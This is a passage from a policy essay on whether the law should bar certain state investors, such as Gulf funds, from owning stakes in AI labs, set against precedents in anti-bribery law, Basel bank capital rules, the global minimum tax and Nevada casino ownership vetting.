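The independent labs would also have to replace the money, most likely with more from the technology companies that already supply their computing power and chips. Losing a passive shareholder in Abu Dhabi might therefore leave a lab more dependent on an American supplier.

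One answer is that a rule usually falls hardest on whoever does most of what it forbids. A ban on dumping waste burdens the dirtiest factory most, and few people think that unfair. But the comparison is imperfect because self-funded companies can do similar harm. Amazon, for example, has built data centres in the UAE without needing Emirati shareholders.

Extending the floor to parent companies would make the law look fairer without changing much, because Alphabet doesn't have to sell new shares to pay for its models. A limit on where companies may put their most powerful models would treat self-funded and investor-funded labs more evenly. Public money could also replace the lost investment. In 2025 the American government bought Intel shares for $8.9 billion, roughly the most that all the state funds together could have put into OpenAI's March 2026 round. But a government that owned part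 of a lab would no longer be a neutral regulator.

### A small stake or a data centre

Some critics of a floor accept that Gulf governments are a danger but think the danger comes from data centres in the Gulf rather than from shareholdings. A fund that owns 1% of Anthropic can't run its models, but a government can seize the machines in a data centre on its territory. Or it could rent them to run its own systems, such as Falcon Eye, Abu Dhabi's network of surveillance cameras.

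The US government has tolerated small stakes in sensitive businesses, even those held by investors from rival states. According to CEPA's article, the Chinese rare earth company Shenghe Resources owns almost 8% of MP Materials, which owns the only rare earth mine and processing site in the United States.

This objection seems right about national security. A floor on ownership would not have stopped Amazon from building data centres in the UAE, and a lab with no Gulf shareholders could still build there. Rules on location, customers and access to weights address the security risks directly, and regular outside audits could show who uses the data centres.

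The objection is weaker where the worry is about enriching repressive governments, since only a limit on ownership keeps them from profiting as a lab grows. A floor might also remove one source of pressure on labs to build abroad, but OpenAI's dealings in Abu Dhabi are only weak evidence that investors apply such pressure.

### The government's own interests

A government would have to enforce a floor, and the American government has begun to buy shares itself. Since the start of President Trump's second term, it has announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Its 9.9% stake in Intel rose in value to as much as $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion.

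The US government could take stakes in AI labs next. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, July 2026) covered a proposal for a stake that would have been worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Trump later told TIME that he might take stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic but ruled out nationalising the leading labs, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

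A Senate bill, S. 4825, goes much further. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) explains that the bill would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a public fund, which would pay the public as it grew. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, and the government would get votes and seats on the companies' boards. The companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

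Under this bill, the American government would have far more power over a lab than any Gulf fund is known to have. Supporters can answer that Americans elect their government and that the profits would go to the public. But a government that owns shares in a lab gains when the lab's valuation rises, so it would have a financial reason to approve any investor who pushes the price up, including one that a neutral regulator would refuse.

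The president's family has also received money from a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs MGX. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the company agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency business, The Wall Street Journal reported. Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*, reports that World Liberty confirmed the transaction to Fortune. World Liberty later launched a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the dollar, which MGX used to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

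Semafor's *UAE royal took stake in Trump family firm, WSJ reports* (2026) notes that the deal came months before the United States agreed to sell advanced chips to the UAE. A World Liberty spokesperson told Fortune that any claim of a connection with the chip decision was "100% false" and that it was wrong to hold the company to a standard no similar company faced. The White House said Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are no conflicts of interest.

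In November 2026 CBS News asked Trump whether foreign investors in his family's crypto company thought they were buying influence, and he answered, "I don't know." IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence Through His Family's Crypto* reports the interview and adds that nobody has established a link between the deals. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee, who can demand documents from January 2027, plan to investigate.

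Even if the deals had no effect on policy, the president would have to act against a business partner of his family to enforce a floor that excluded MGX. This is a serious reason to doubt that the present administration would write a strict floor or enforce one evenly, but a weaker reason to have no floor. The same officials already decide which foreign investments to block and which chip exports to license, one deal at a time and mostly in private. A statute with fixed criteria would leave them less discretion. Congress could also create an independent inspector with the power to demand documents, as it did for American spending on rebuilding Afghanistan.

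### How a weak floor can backfire

A floor can make things worse if lawmakers set it too low or apply it to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could happen with safety standards for AI products. Their model has a regulator and two companies. The generalist builds a general AI model, and the specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game runs in this order:

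1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist adds more safety or leaves the model as it is.
5. The companies sell the product and share the revenue.

Either company can withdraw, and then neither earns anything. In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, so the revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

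Suppose that the companies split the revenue evenly and that there is no rule. Each earns half a unit for every unit of safety it adds, so each stops at 0.25, where the next improvement would cost more than it brings in. The product ends up with a safety of 0.5. Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.4 and leaves the generalist alone. The generalist compares two choices:

If it adds 0.25 as before, it earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

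If it adds nothing, it earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Under the floor, the generalist adds nothing to the product's safety, and the specialist has to do all the work to meet the standard. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.04). The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Without the floor, adding nothing would not have been profitable for the generalist, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25.

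The table gives the results of several rules, all with an even split.

| Minimum safety required | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist alone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the specialist alone | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the generalist alone | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

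If the companies split the revenue evenly, a floor on the specialist alone reduces safety when it is above 0.375 and below 0.5, and a lower floor changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that however the companies divide the revenue, some floor on the specialist alone reduces safety, as long as each company gets part of the revenue. They found the same effect in simulations of a more complicated version in which companies also invest in performance.

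The last row of the table supports the case for a floor. Both companies earn more under the strict rule than under no rule, and the product is twice as safe. They could not have reached this result by promising each other to do so, because once the generalist had done its share, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it had agreed. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

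The model requires two companies that work on the same product in turn, so it doesn't carry over directly to a lab choosing its shareholders. The closest parallel is how venture funds are checked, since a venture firm decides whose money to manage and a lab then decides whether to admit the firm. If a law made labs check venture firms for money from a short list of barred governments, the firms might stop making their own wider checks, and the labs might check only for those governments. The remedy would be to apply the law to the firms as well, or to lengthen the list.

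A low floor could also make disputed money more respectable. If the law barred only America's adversaries, a lab that took Gulf money could answer its critics by pointing out that the law allows it. This would do the most damage to a lab that still held itself to a stricter standard.

### What an international floor would add

An American law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind's parent and xAI at once, so the United States doesn't need a treaty to end a race among its own labs. A treaty could still help by stopping a barred fund from moving its money to Mistral, or to a new lab in a country with no such rule. It would also reassure governments that their own labs weren't giving up money that foreign rivals would take.

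The countries would first have to agree on what a state investor is. American reviewers judge a fund by its manager, so they would not treat SoftBank's Vision Fund as Saudi, but a country that looked at the source of the money might. If both countries joined the treaty and kept their own definitions, the fund would invest through the more lenient one. The members would also have to decide whether governments may fund their own labs. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI companies that had raised both government and private venture capital, which found that 71% had received the government money first. Britain launched a £500 million fund for its own AI companies in 2026. Neither China nor Britain would be likely to sign a ban on all state money, so the treaty would have to restrict only money from foreign states.

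Monitoring would be harder still. According to CEPA's article, money often crosses borders through subsidiaries, holding companies and private equity funds that obscure who owns it. Members would need to share their ownership records.

Two sets of international standards already cover state investment, both written after a wave of purchases by sovereign wealth funds in the 2000s. The Santiago Principles apply to the funds. A working group of more than twenty countries, including the UAE, Qatar, Singapore and the United States, drew up the 24 principles in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund. They call on a fund to do the following:

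- publish its purpose, its legal basis and where its money comes from;
- keep its managers' decisions independent of the government that owns it;
- invest on financial grounds, or disclose any other considerations;
- avoid using privileged information or improper government influence to compete with private companies;
- disclose its general approach to voting its shares.

MGX appears to conflict with the principle of independence, because its chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. It may not meet the principles' definition of a sovereign wealth fund, since that definition excludes ordinary state-owned companies and MGX also manages other institutions' money. The principles are voluntary in any case. Funds assess their own compliance, and nobody penalises those that fall short.

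In 2008 and 2009 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, issued the matching guidance for countries that receive the money. It advised governments not to put up protectionist barriers against foreign investors or discriminate between investors in similar circumstances. Governments may add restrictions to protect national security if their ordinary laws are not enough, but the restrictions should be transparent, proportionate to the risk and open to review. This guidance isn't binding either, and in some respects it weighs against a floor. It does not support excluding an investor because of its government's human rights record, and a list of banned countries could conflict with the principle of equal treatment.

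An international floor would therefore have to go beyond both standards and penalize countries that stay out. Otherwise, the more countries joined, the more money from barred investors would be available to the rest. As in the earlier game between two labs, a penalty works only if it is larger than the gain from staying out. Members could refuse to export advanced chips to countries without a floor, or keep labs with barred shareholders out of their markets. The chip penalty would depend mainly on the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips. The US government would have to withhold chips from some of the countries it has been encouraging to buy them, including the UAE.

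## Floors meant to stop undercutting: bribery, bank capital and company tax

Governments have set international floors before, because they feared that companies or countries with looser rules would take business from stricter ones. The United States banned foreign bribery in 1977 and spent twenty years persuading other rich countries to do the same. In the 1980s it pressed for a common minimum for bank capital, and in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax for large companies. The bribery ban is the closest parallel to a floor on investors, because American companies at first had to obey it alone.

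### America's ban on foreign bribery

After revelations that American companies had paid off senior officials around the world, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made it a crime for them to bribe foreign officials. No country had tried to criminalise bribery outside its own borders before, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bribery Beyond Borders* (2025). German or Japanese companies could still bribe a minister to win the same contract, so American companies were like a lab that is alone in refusing an investor.

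For its report *Impact Of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act On U.S. Business*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 250 companies picked at random from the Fortune 1000 list. More than 30% of those that replied said they had lost overseas business because of the act. But GAO added that nobody had quantifiable evidence of the act's effect on foreign business, and companies that disliked it had a reason to exaggerate.

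Researchers who looked at trade and investment disagreed. Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, found no difference in American industry's market share between countries where companies called the law an important obstacle and other countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (1)* reports that American trade grew faster with the countries known for bribery between 1978 and 1980.

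Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, reached the opposite conclusion. Four measures of American business activity in bribe-prone countries all fell sharply after 1977. He concluded that the law had weakened American companies without making bribery much less important in international business. If he was right, a country that acted alone harmed its own companies and did little to reduce bribery. Graham's figures cover only the first few years, when many deals signed before the law were still running, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Bribe-prone countries also differ from others in many ways, which makes it hard to attribute either result to the law alone.

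### How the ban became a treaty

In 1988 Congress amended the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and required the president to negotiate with the other members of the OECD. The talks produced the Anti-Bribery Convention, signed at the end of 1997 and in force from 1999. Each country that joins promises to punish its own companies for bribing foreign officials. The original signatories accounted for 64% of the world's exports and 85% of its overseas direct investment, according to *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017). The convention now has 46 members, not including China, Singapore or Taiwan.

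Members check one another in stages. The first two reviews covered whether each country had passed suitable laws and was applying them. The third, which began in 2010, covered enforcement. Reviewers visited each country and described how it had handled particular cases, and no single government could block a report. In the report on Australia, reviewers complained that only one of the 28 cases referred to the police had led to prosecutions. Reviewers can put pressure on a government only by embarrassing it. The chairman of the working group said of its member states, "we cannot literally force them to do anything."

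Embarrassment seems to have had some effect. Members brought 259 foreign bribery cases between 2005 and 2009 and 641 between 2010 and 2014, according to Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*. But a few countries, such as the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, brought most of the cases. In 2013 the head of the OECD said that more than half of the members had done little or nothing.

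### A survey experiment in Vietnam

A treaty that punishes bribery also makes companies less willing to admit to it, so ordinary surveys can understate how common it is. When researchers in Vietnam asked foreign companies directly about informal payments, the proportion of companies from the treaty's member countries that declined to answer rose from 26% to 33% after the 2010 reviews began.

Jensen and Malesky avoided this problem with a list experiment. Foreign companies received a list of things that businesses do to speed up registration, such as hiring a local law firm, and reported only how many they had done. A random half of the companies got a list with one extra item, an informal payment to speed things up. Nobody could tell which items a particular company had counted, but the difference between the two averages reveals how common the payment was:

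Average with the extra item: 1.882

Average without it: 1.629

Difference: 0.253, so about 25% of the companies had paid

Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that registered in Vietnam before the enforcement reviews began with those that registered afterward. Their data came from seven annual surveys and covered 5,689 companies that arrived after 2005.

| Company's home country | Paid a bribe, registered before 2010 | Paid a bribe, registered from 2010 |
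|---|---|---|
| Member of the convention | 30% | about 22% |
| Not a member | 21% | nearly 27% |

Companies from member countries went from being more likely to bribe than other companies to being less likely. After adjusting for industry, company size and similar differences, Jensen and Malesky estimated that bribery by members' companies fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to other companies. Most of that relative change came from a 14.4-point increase in bribery among the other companies.

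Enforcement at home made a large difference. Jensen and Malesky separated members that had investigated or punished any of their companies from members that hadn't:

Some enforcement: 14.4 − 22.5 = 8.1 points less bribery than before

No enforcement: 14.4 − 13.9 = 0.5 points more, or almost no change

Companies whose governments did nothing therefore bribed about as often as before, while those from outside the convention bribed more. Jensen and Malesky think the first group held back for fear of damaging their reputations. The estimate for that group is imprecise, though. The experiment is also limited to direct payments during registration in one country, and the results for kickbacks on government contracts were weaker.

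### Whether bribery moved to other companies

The increase among companies from outside the convention was a surprise. After Vietnam joined the World Trade Organization in 2007 and foreign money poured in, corruption may have risen among all companies except those the convention restrained. Or the convention may have caused the increase by leaving more business for companies that could still bribe.

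*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) models how the second explanation would work. Companies decide whether to enter a foreign market, and each earns less as more of them enter. A company can enter honestly and risk failing, or pay a bribe that guarantees entry. The convention makes bribery more expensive for companies from member countries, so fewer of them enter. This raises the profits available to everyone else, so more companies from non-member countries find a bribe worth paying. Companies from member countries can also pay a local firm to bribe for them.

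Evidence from Vietnam fits this account. After 2010, the share of new foreign companies and capital that came from countries enforcing the convention fell, while the share from other countries rose. Companies from enforcing countries were also more likely to bribe through local subcontractors. But this evidence is indirect, and companies from other countries could have been growing for other reasons.

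Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* states that the outsiders' increase was large enough to cancel out the members' improvement. The published numbers allow a rough check. About 59% of the foreign investors in Vietnam came from member countries. If that mix stayed the same, the unadjusted figures give:

Before 2010: 0.59 × 30% + 0.41 × 21% = 26%

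From 2010: 0.59 × 22% + 0.41 × 27% = 24%

The adjusted estimates give a different answer, because they show a smaller fall for members (14.4 − 19.3 = −4.9 points) and a larger rise for the rest:

0.59 × (−4.9) + 0.41 × 14.4 = 3.0 points more bribery overall

So total bribery fell or rose slightly, depending on the adjustment. Either way, it did not fall nearly as much as bribery by the companies the convention was meant to control.

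Crippa and colleagues looked for the same pattern worldwide, using 1,445 alleged cases of companies bribing foreign officials between 2000 and 2019. They counted only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country, because a country that prosecutes its own companies vigorously will look more corrupt than it is. They then compared countries that had entered the third stage of review with countries that had not yet entered it or had never joined.

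Six years after a country's review, the gap in bribery cases between its companies and those from other countries had widened by about one case a year. Companies from a typical reviewed country had been involved in 0.74 cases a year before the review, so even ending all their bribery could not explain the whole change. This suggests that bribery by the other countries' companies rose.

To separate the two effects, Crippa and colleagues measured how strongly members' companies competed with outsiders in each foreign market. Where the two groups hardly competed, outsiders had little bribery to take over, so any change there should come from members behaving better. The table shows the change in annual recorded cases per 10,000 pairs of home and host countries. The average before review was about seven.

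| Competition with outsiders | Total change in the gap | Members' reduction (assumed the same everywhere) | Outsiders' increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| High | 20 | 7 | 13 |

In the most competitive markets, outsiders' bribery grew by almost twice as much as members' bribery fell. This is the best evidence that a floor can push forbidden conduct towards companies it doesn't cover, but the last column depends on the assumption in the third. If members cut their bribery most where competition was strongest, perhaps because they had bribed most there, then some of the 13 comes from their cuts and not from a rise among outsiders. The table also doesn't show that total bribery rose worldwide, since a given market may have fewer outsiders than members.

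### American prosecutors and the pause of 2025

A 1998 amendment extended the American bribery law to foreign companies that carried out any part of the bribery in the United States. Crippa and colleagues' data include 351 cases that first emerged in neither the company's home country nor the country of the bribe. American authorities opened 231 of them.

Christensen, Maffett and Rauter's *Policeman for the World* (2020) found that investment in countries with a high risk of corruption fell after the United States stepped up bribery cases in the mid-2000s. It fell at least as much for companies from other countries as for American ones, so a single powerful country can apply part of its floor to foreign companies without a treaty. American executives also seem to have noticed a difference. The share of American companies that said they had lost business to corrupt competitors fell from 44%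 in 2006 to 24% in 2015, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *U.S. Companies Are Losing Out on Deals to Corrupt Competitors*.

American bribery prosecutions didn't necessarily push other governments to follow. Acorn and Allen's *Transnational Legal Spillover* found that an American case against a foreign company did not predict enforcement by that company's home country, after accounting for how much the home country exported to corrupt places.

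In February 2025 President Trump paused most enforcement of the 1977 law for 180 days, saying it made American companies less competitive, the same complaint that had led to the convention. The Justice Department ended the pause in June with guidelines that give priority to cases involving drug cartels, national security or harm to American companies. According to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), two companies settled with the department in the second half of 2025 and a third faced charges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the law through civil cases, brought no new ones that year.

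Enforcement has since continued at a low level. By July 2026 the Justice Department had listed one corporate case for the year, according to McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*. That case was against the grain trader Scoular, whose customs brokers had bribed Mexican officials. Mondaq's summer 2026 edition reports that the department also asked courts to dismiss some prominent older cases. But it still pursued individuals, and in November it brought its first case under a newer law aimed at foreign officials who demand bribes, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026).

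Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause and cuts in staff have weakened American enforcement and leadership. Kozlov (2026) sees signs in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement* that European governments will uphold the ban without the United States. The European Union adopted a new anti-corruption directive in 2026, and in October authorities in Australia and Brazil settled long-running foreign bribery cases, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

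It is too early to tell whether bribery has increased. Scoular's brokers paid bribes between 2013 and 2019, and the case ended in 2026, so any bribes paid during the pause may not come to light until the 2030s.

### Bank capital

A bank lends out money that it has mostly borrowed from depositors and others. The rest belongs to its shareholders and is called capital. If loans go bad, the shareholders lose their money first, so a bank with more capital is safer. Capital is also expensive, because shareholders want a higher return than depositors do. Suppose that shareholders expect 12% and depositors accept 6%. A $100 loan then costs the bank:

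With $8 of capital: 8 × 12% + 92 × 6% = $6.48 a year

With $3 of capital: 3 × 12% + 97 × 6% = $6.18 a year

A bank that must hold less capital can offer a lower interest rate and win the customer. A government that demands more capital makes its banks safer, but they may lose lending to foreign banks.

Congress faced this problem after the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, when American banks had too little capital to absorb possible losses. It told regulators to set capital standards and to seek similar ones abroad. American bankers complained in particular about Japanese banks, which had less capital and were expanding quickly. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard. Other countries feared that the two would apply it to any foreign bank in New York or London, and most rich countries soon negotiated a common standard. The Basel Accord of July 1988 required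 international banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992.

*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that the Accord was less a solution to a shared problem than an American attempt to make Japanese banks bear part of the cost of American regulation. If so, it worked badly at first. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (Wagster, 1996) tracked bank share prices in seven countries around the announcements that led to the Accord. Shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32% in total, and no other country's bank shareholders made a significant gain. Japanese bank shares should have fallen if the Accord was going to take away those banks' advantage.

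Part of the explanation is probably a concession Japan obtained. Its banks owned many shares in other companies, and the Accord let them count 45% of the unrealised gains on those shares as capital. These gains were large because Tokyo's stock market was booming. When the market fell after 1990, so did the banks' capital, and the Accord began to restrain them in a way its negotiators hadn't planned. Peek and Rosengren (1997), in *The International Transmission of Financial Shocks*, found that Japanese banks then cut their lending in the United States.

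Banks soon found ways around the risk weights. Loans to companies counted in full, mortgages at half their value, and loans to the governments of rich countries at zero. A bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to companies, whether the borrower was very safe or close to bankruptcy. Riskier companies paid more interest, so banks had a reason to sell their safe loans and keep the risky ones. This made the banks less safe while their capital ratios looked the same.

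Some banks also moved loans into separate companies that borrowed from investors, and promised to repay those investors if anything went wrong. *Securitization Without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that banks structured these promises to reduce the capital they had to hold. When the assets lost value in 2007 and 2008, the banks bore most of the losses.

Later versions of the Accord tried to close such gaps. The second, in 2004, let large banks estimate their own risks, which gave them a new way to reduce the capital they needed. The last part of the third version, which regulators agreed in 2017, limits how far these estimates can go. Suppose that the standard weights give a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, but its own estimate is $50 billion:

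Assets the bank must count: 72.5% × $100 billion = $72.5 billion

Minimum capital: 8% × $72.5 billion = $5.8 billion, instead of $4 billion

The Basel Committee writes the standards but cannot impose them. Each country has to pass its own rules, and countries have been slow to adopt this version. The European Union began to apply most of it in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading until 2027. Britain chose to start in January 2027. American regulators proposed a strict version in 2023, which would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. Banks fought it, and regulators later appointed by President Trump set out to write a lighter one. The European Union and Britain both cited uncertainty about American plans as a reason for their delays.

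The best measurement of leakage in banking comes from Britain, where regulators set a separate capital requirement for each bank, often above the common minimum of 8%. Foreign banks' branches in Britain were exempt from these extra requirements because their home countries supervised them. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) found that British-regulated banks lent less when their requirements rose, and that the foreign branches lent more, replacing about a third of the lost lending. Two thirds of the effect remained, a much better result than the bribery convention achieved in its most competitive markets. The branches may have lacked the customers or staff to replace more of the lending.

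### A minimum tax on large companies

Countries also compete for companies by cutting taxes. The average corporate tax rate fell from about 28% in 2000 to 21% in the early 2020s, according to the OECD. Companies can benefit from low rates without moving their factories. For example, a subsidiary in a low-tax country can own the group's patents and charge the rest of the group for using them. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) found that foreign companies in low-tax countries made far more profit relative to the wages they paid than local companies did, which suggested that much of their profit came from elsewhere. The paper estimated that multinationals shifted about 36% of their foreign profits to such countries in 2015.

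The agreement of October 2021 sets a minimum of 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. It works country by country. Suppose that a German company has a subsidiary that earns €100 million in a country where it pays 5%:

Tax paid there: 5% × €100 million = €5 million

Top-up tax: (15% − 5%) × €100 million = €10 million

The subsidiary's country has the first chance to collect the €10 million. If it doesn't, Germany collects it from the parent company. If Germany doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. The actual top-up is slightly smaller because the rules exempt an amount linked to the subsidiary's payroll, buildings and equipment.

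A country therefore gains little by staying out. If it keeps a tax rate of 5%, large foreign companies still pay 15%, and another government gets the difference. Several low-tax countries responded by collecting the difference themselves. Ireland introduced a 15% minimum for large groups in 2024, and Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates did so in 2025.

Much of the early evidence is forecasts, because companies' first returns under the rules weren't due until mid-2026. OECD economists estimated in 2024 that the minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year and cut the share of multinational profits taxed below 15% from about 36% to 7%. The economists assumed that governments would apply the rules widely and that companies wouldn't find new ways around them.

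Governments can also compete through subsidies. The agreement treats certain tax credits, which a government pays in cash if necessary, as extra income for the company instead of a tax cut. Suppose that a country charges the subsidiary the full 15% but returns €10 million as such a credit:

Tax rate under the rules: €15 million ÷ (€100 million + €10 million) = 13.6%

Top-up tax: (15% − 13.6%) × €110 million = about €1.5 million

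Net payment: €15 million − €10 million + €1.5 million = €6.5 million

The company pays €6.5 million, compared with €15 million if the country had instead cut its tax rate to 5%. The floor on tax rates holds, but countries with money to spend can still undercut the others.

### The exemption for American companies

The United States helped to negotiate the agreement, but Congress never adopted it. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. It dropped the idea after the other G7 countries agreed in June to an exemption for those companies. The wider group of countries agreed to the details in January 2026. If a country taxes the profits of an American group's subsidiary too lightly, now only that country can collect the top-up.

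In return, the United States keeps its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits, at an effective rate of about 14%. The American tax uses the average for all foreign countries combined. If an American group earns $100 million in a country that charges 5% and $100 million in one that charges 25%, it pays:

($5 million + $25 million) ÷ $200 million = 15%

The average is above the American minimum, so the group owes nothing more to the United States. A German group with the same subsidiaries would owe another $10 million for the first one.

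This also weakens low-tax countries' reason to charge the minimum themselves. Before the exemption, a country that gave up the $10 million from an American subsidiary would have handed it to another government. Now it could let the company keep the money and hope to attract more investment. But countries that have already introduced the tax may not want to lose the revenue, and a special rate for American companies could cause trouble with the other members.

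### Monitoring, outsiders and the strongest country

| | Bribery convention | Basel Accord | Minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors companies | Police and prosecutors at home, and sometimes in the United States | National bank supervisors | Tax authorities in every country where a group operates |
| Who monitors governments | Other members, through public reports | The Basel Committee, through public assessments | Other members, who decide whether a country's rules qualify |
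| What happens to outsiders | They can bribe unless another country prosecutes them | They may lose access to the main banking centres | Another country taxes their companies |
| Measured leakage | From none to more than the whole gain, depending on competition | About a third, for stricter British requirements | Too early to measure |
| The United States in 2026 | Fewer corporate cases | Latest standard not in force | Its companies largely exempt |

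The minimum tax deals best with countries that don't join, because refusing doesn't help them undercut the members. Members can collect the tax that those countries leave uncollected. Under the bribery convention, members can't win back a contract that a company from a non-member country won with a bribe. A shared limit on who may fund AI labs would have the same problem, since no member could take back the profit that a barred fund makes in a country without the rule.

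Monitoring was weakest where a government's own companies stood to lose from it. A government that prosecutes a company for bribing a foreign minister may lose the contract for its country, and the people the prosecution protects live abroad. Bank supervisors have a stronger reason to enforce the Basel rules, because their own taxpayers may have to rescue a failed bank, but they have still granted concessions. Tax authorities have the strongest incentive because they keep what they collect.

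All three floors also depended on the United States. Its large market gave foreign companies a reason to obey American bribery law and other banking countries a reason to accept the Basel Accord. The United States later held back on all three, citing the competitiveness of its own companies. The bribery convention and the Basel standards have survived so far because other countries kept their own rules, but Europe and Britain have delayed part of the latest banking rules to see what the Americans do.

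## Rules on who may own a business: casinos, football clubs and universities

A floor on AI investors would limit whose money a company may take, whereas the international rules on bribery, bank capital and tax limit what companies do. Governments have tried this kind of limit in a few industries. Nevada vets casino owners, and a public regulator in England vets the owners of football clubs. Congress made American universities choose between a Chinese government programme and some of their defence funding.

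An ownership rule may drive out unwanted money without improving how the business behaves, or it may achieve both but leave the industry short of capital.

### Casino owners in Nevada

Nevada legalised casinos in 1931 and left licensing to local authorities until 1945, when the state took over, according to the law firm Howard & Howard (2020). In the following years gangsters from other states put money into Las Vegas casinos, often through partners with clean records who held the licence. In 1955 the legislature created the Gaming Control Board to oversee casinos and get rid of what Howard & Howard calls "unsavoury elements". In 1959 it added the Nevada Gaming Commission, which makes the final decision on each licence after the Board has investigated the applicant. The investigators check the source of an applicant's money as well as any criminal record.

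The early rules also kept out respectable investors. Every shareholder in a casino company needed a licence, which was impractical for a listed company with thousands of shareholders. Most banks avoided the business. Casinos therefore depended on rich individuals and a few willing lenders, above all a pension fund of the Teamsters, a truck drivers' union with links to organised crime. In 1967 and 1969 Nevada changed its law so that a listed company could own a casino without every shareholder needing a licence. Hotel chains such as Hilton, which could raise far more money than gangsters could, soon entered the business.

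Organised crime didn't leave quickly, however. In 1974 Allen Glick, a property developer, bought the Stardust casino with a loan from the Teamsters' fund. Crime families had helped to arrange the loan, and their associates stole cash from the casino before it reached the accounts. Nevada had vetted and licensed Glick as the owner, but the crime families' power came from the loan. In 1986 a federal jury in Kansas City convicted several crime bosses over the thefts.

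Gangsters had lost their hold on the big casinos by the end of the 1980s. Licensing, the prosecutions, court supervision of the pension fund and the arrival of large companies all contributed, but it is hard to say how much each did.

### Nevada's test for shareholders

For a listed casino company, an investor's duties now depend mainly on how many voting shares it holds.

| Share of a class of voting stock | What the investor must do |
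|---|---|
| Up to 5% | Nothing, unless the Commission calls it in for vetting |
| More than 5% | Report the stake to the regulators |
| More than 10% | Apply to the Commission for a finding that it is suitable |

The 10% rule is in Nevada's gambling law, according to Justia's *2025 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2025). According to a guide from TAG Alliances, a network of professional firms, the Commission can also order any holder of voting shares to apply, however few it owns. Investors such as pension funds can ask for a waiver if they hold the shares only as an investment. An older TAG Alliances guide put the limit for this waiver at 15%.

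Nevada's rules on casino shareholders depend on an investor's purpose as well as the size of their stake. Under a separate procedure in the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 16, Publicly Traded Corporations and Public Offerings of Securities* (2026), people who intend to use certain methods to influence a listed casino company must notify the regulators and apply for a finding of suitability. If the Commission finds a shareholder unsuitable, the company may not pay them dividends or let them vote, and must try to make them give up their shares.

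Unlisted casino companies face stricter ownership rules. Until 2011, an individual generally needed a licence to own any shares in one. The Nevada Gaming Commission (2011) then limited this requirement to people seeking to own more than 5%. *Regulation 15, Corporate Licensees* (Nevada Gaming Commission, 2013) still requires smaller holders to register with the Board.

Nevada's percentages would catch very few investors in a listed AI lab. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes, and Nevada counts only voting shares. Together they own about 28% of the company, so the voting shares are worth at most about 72% of its $1.5 trillion valuation at listing. An investor could buy this much of them before it had to report anything to the regulators:

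72% × $1.5 trillion = $1.08 trillion

5% × $1.08 trillion = $54 billion

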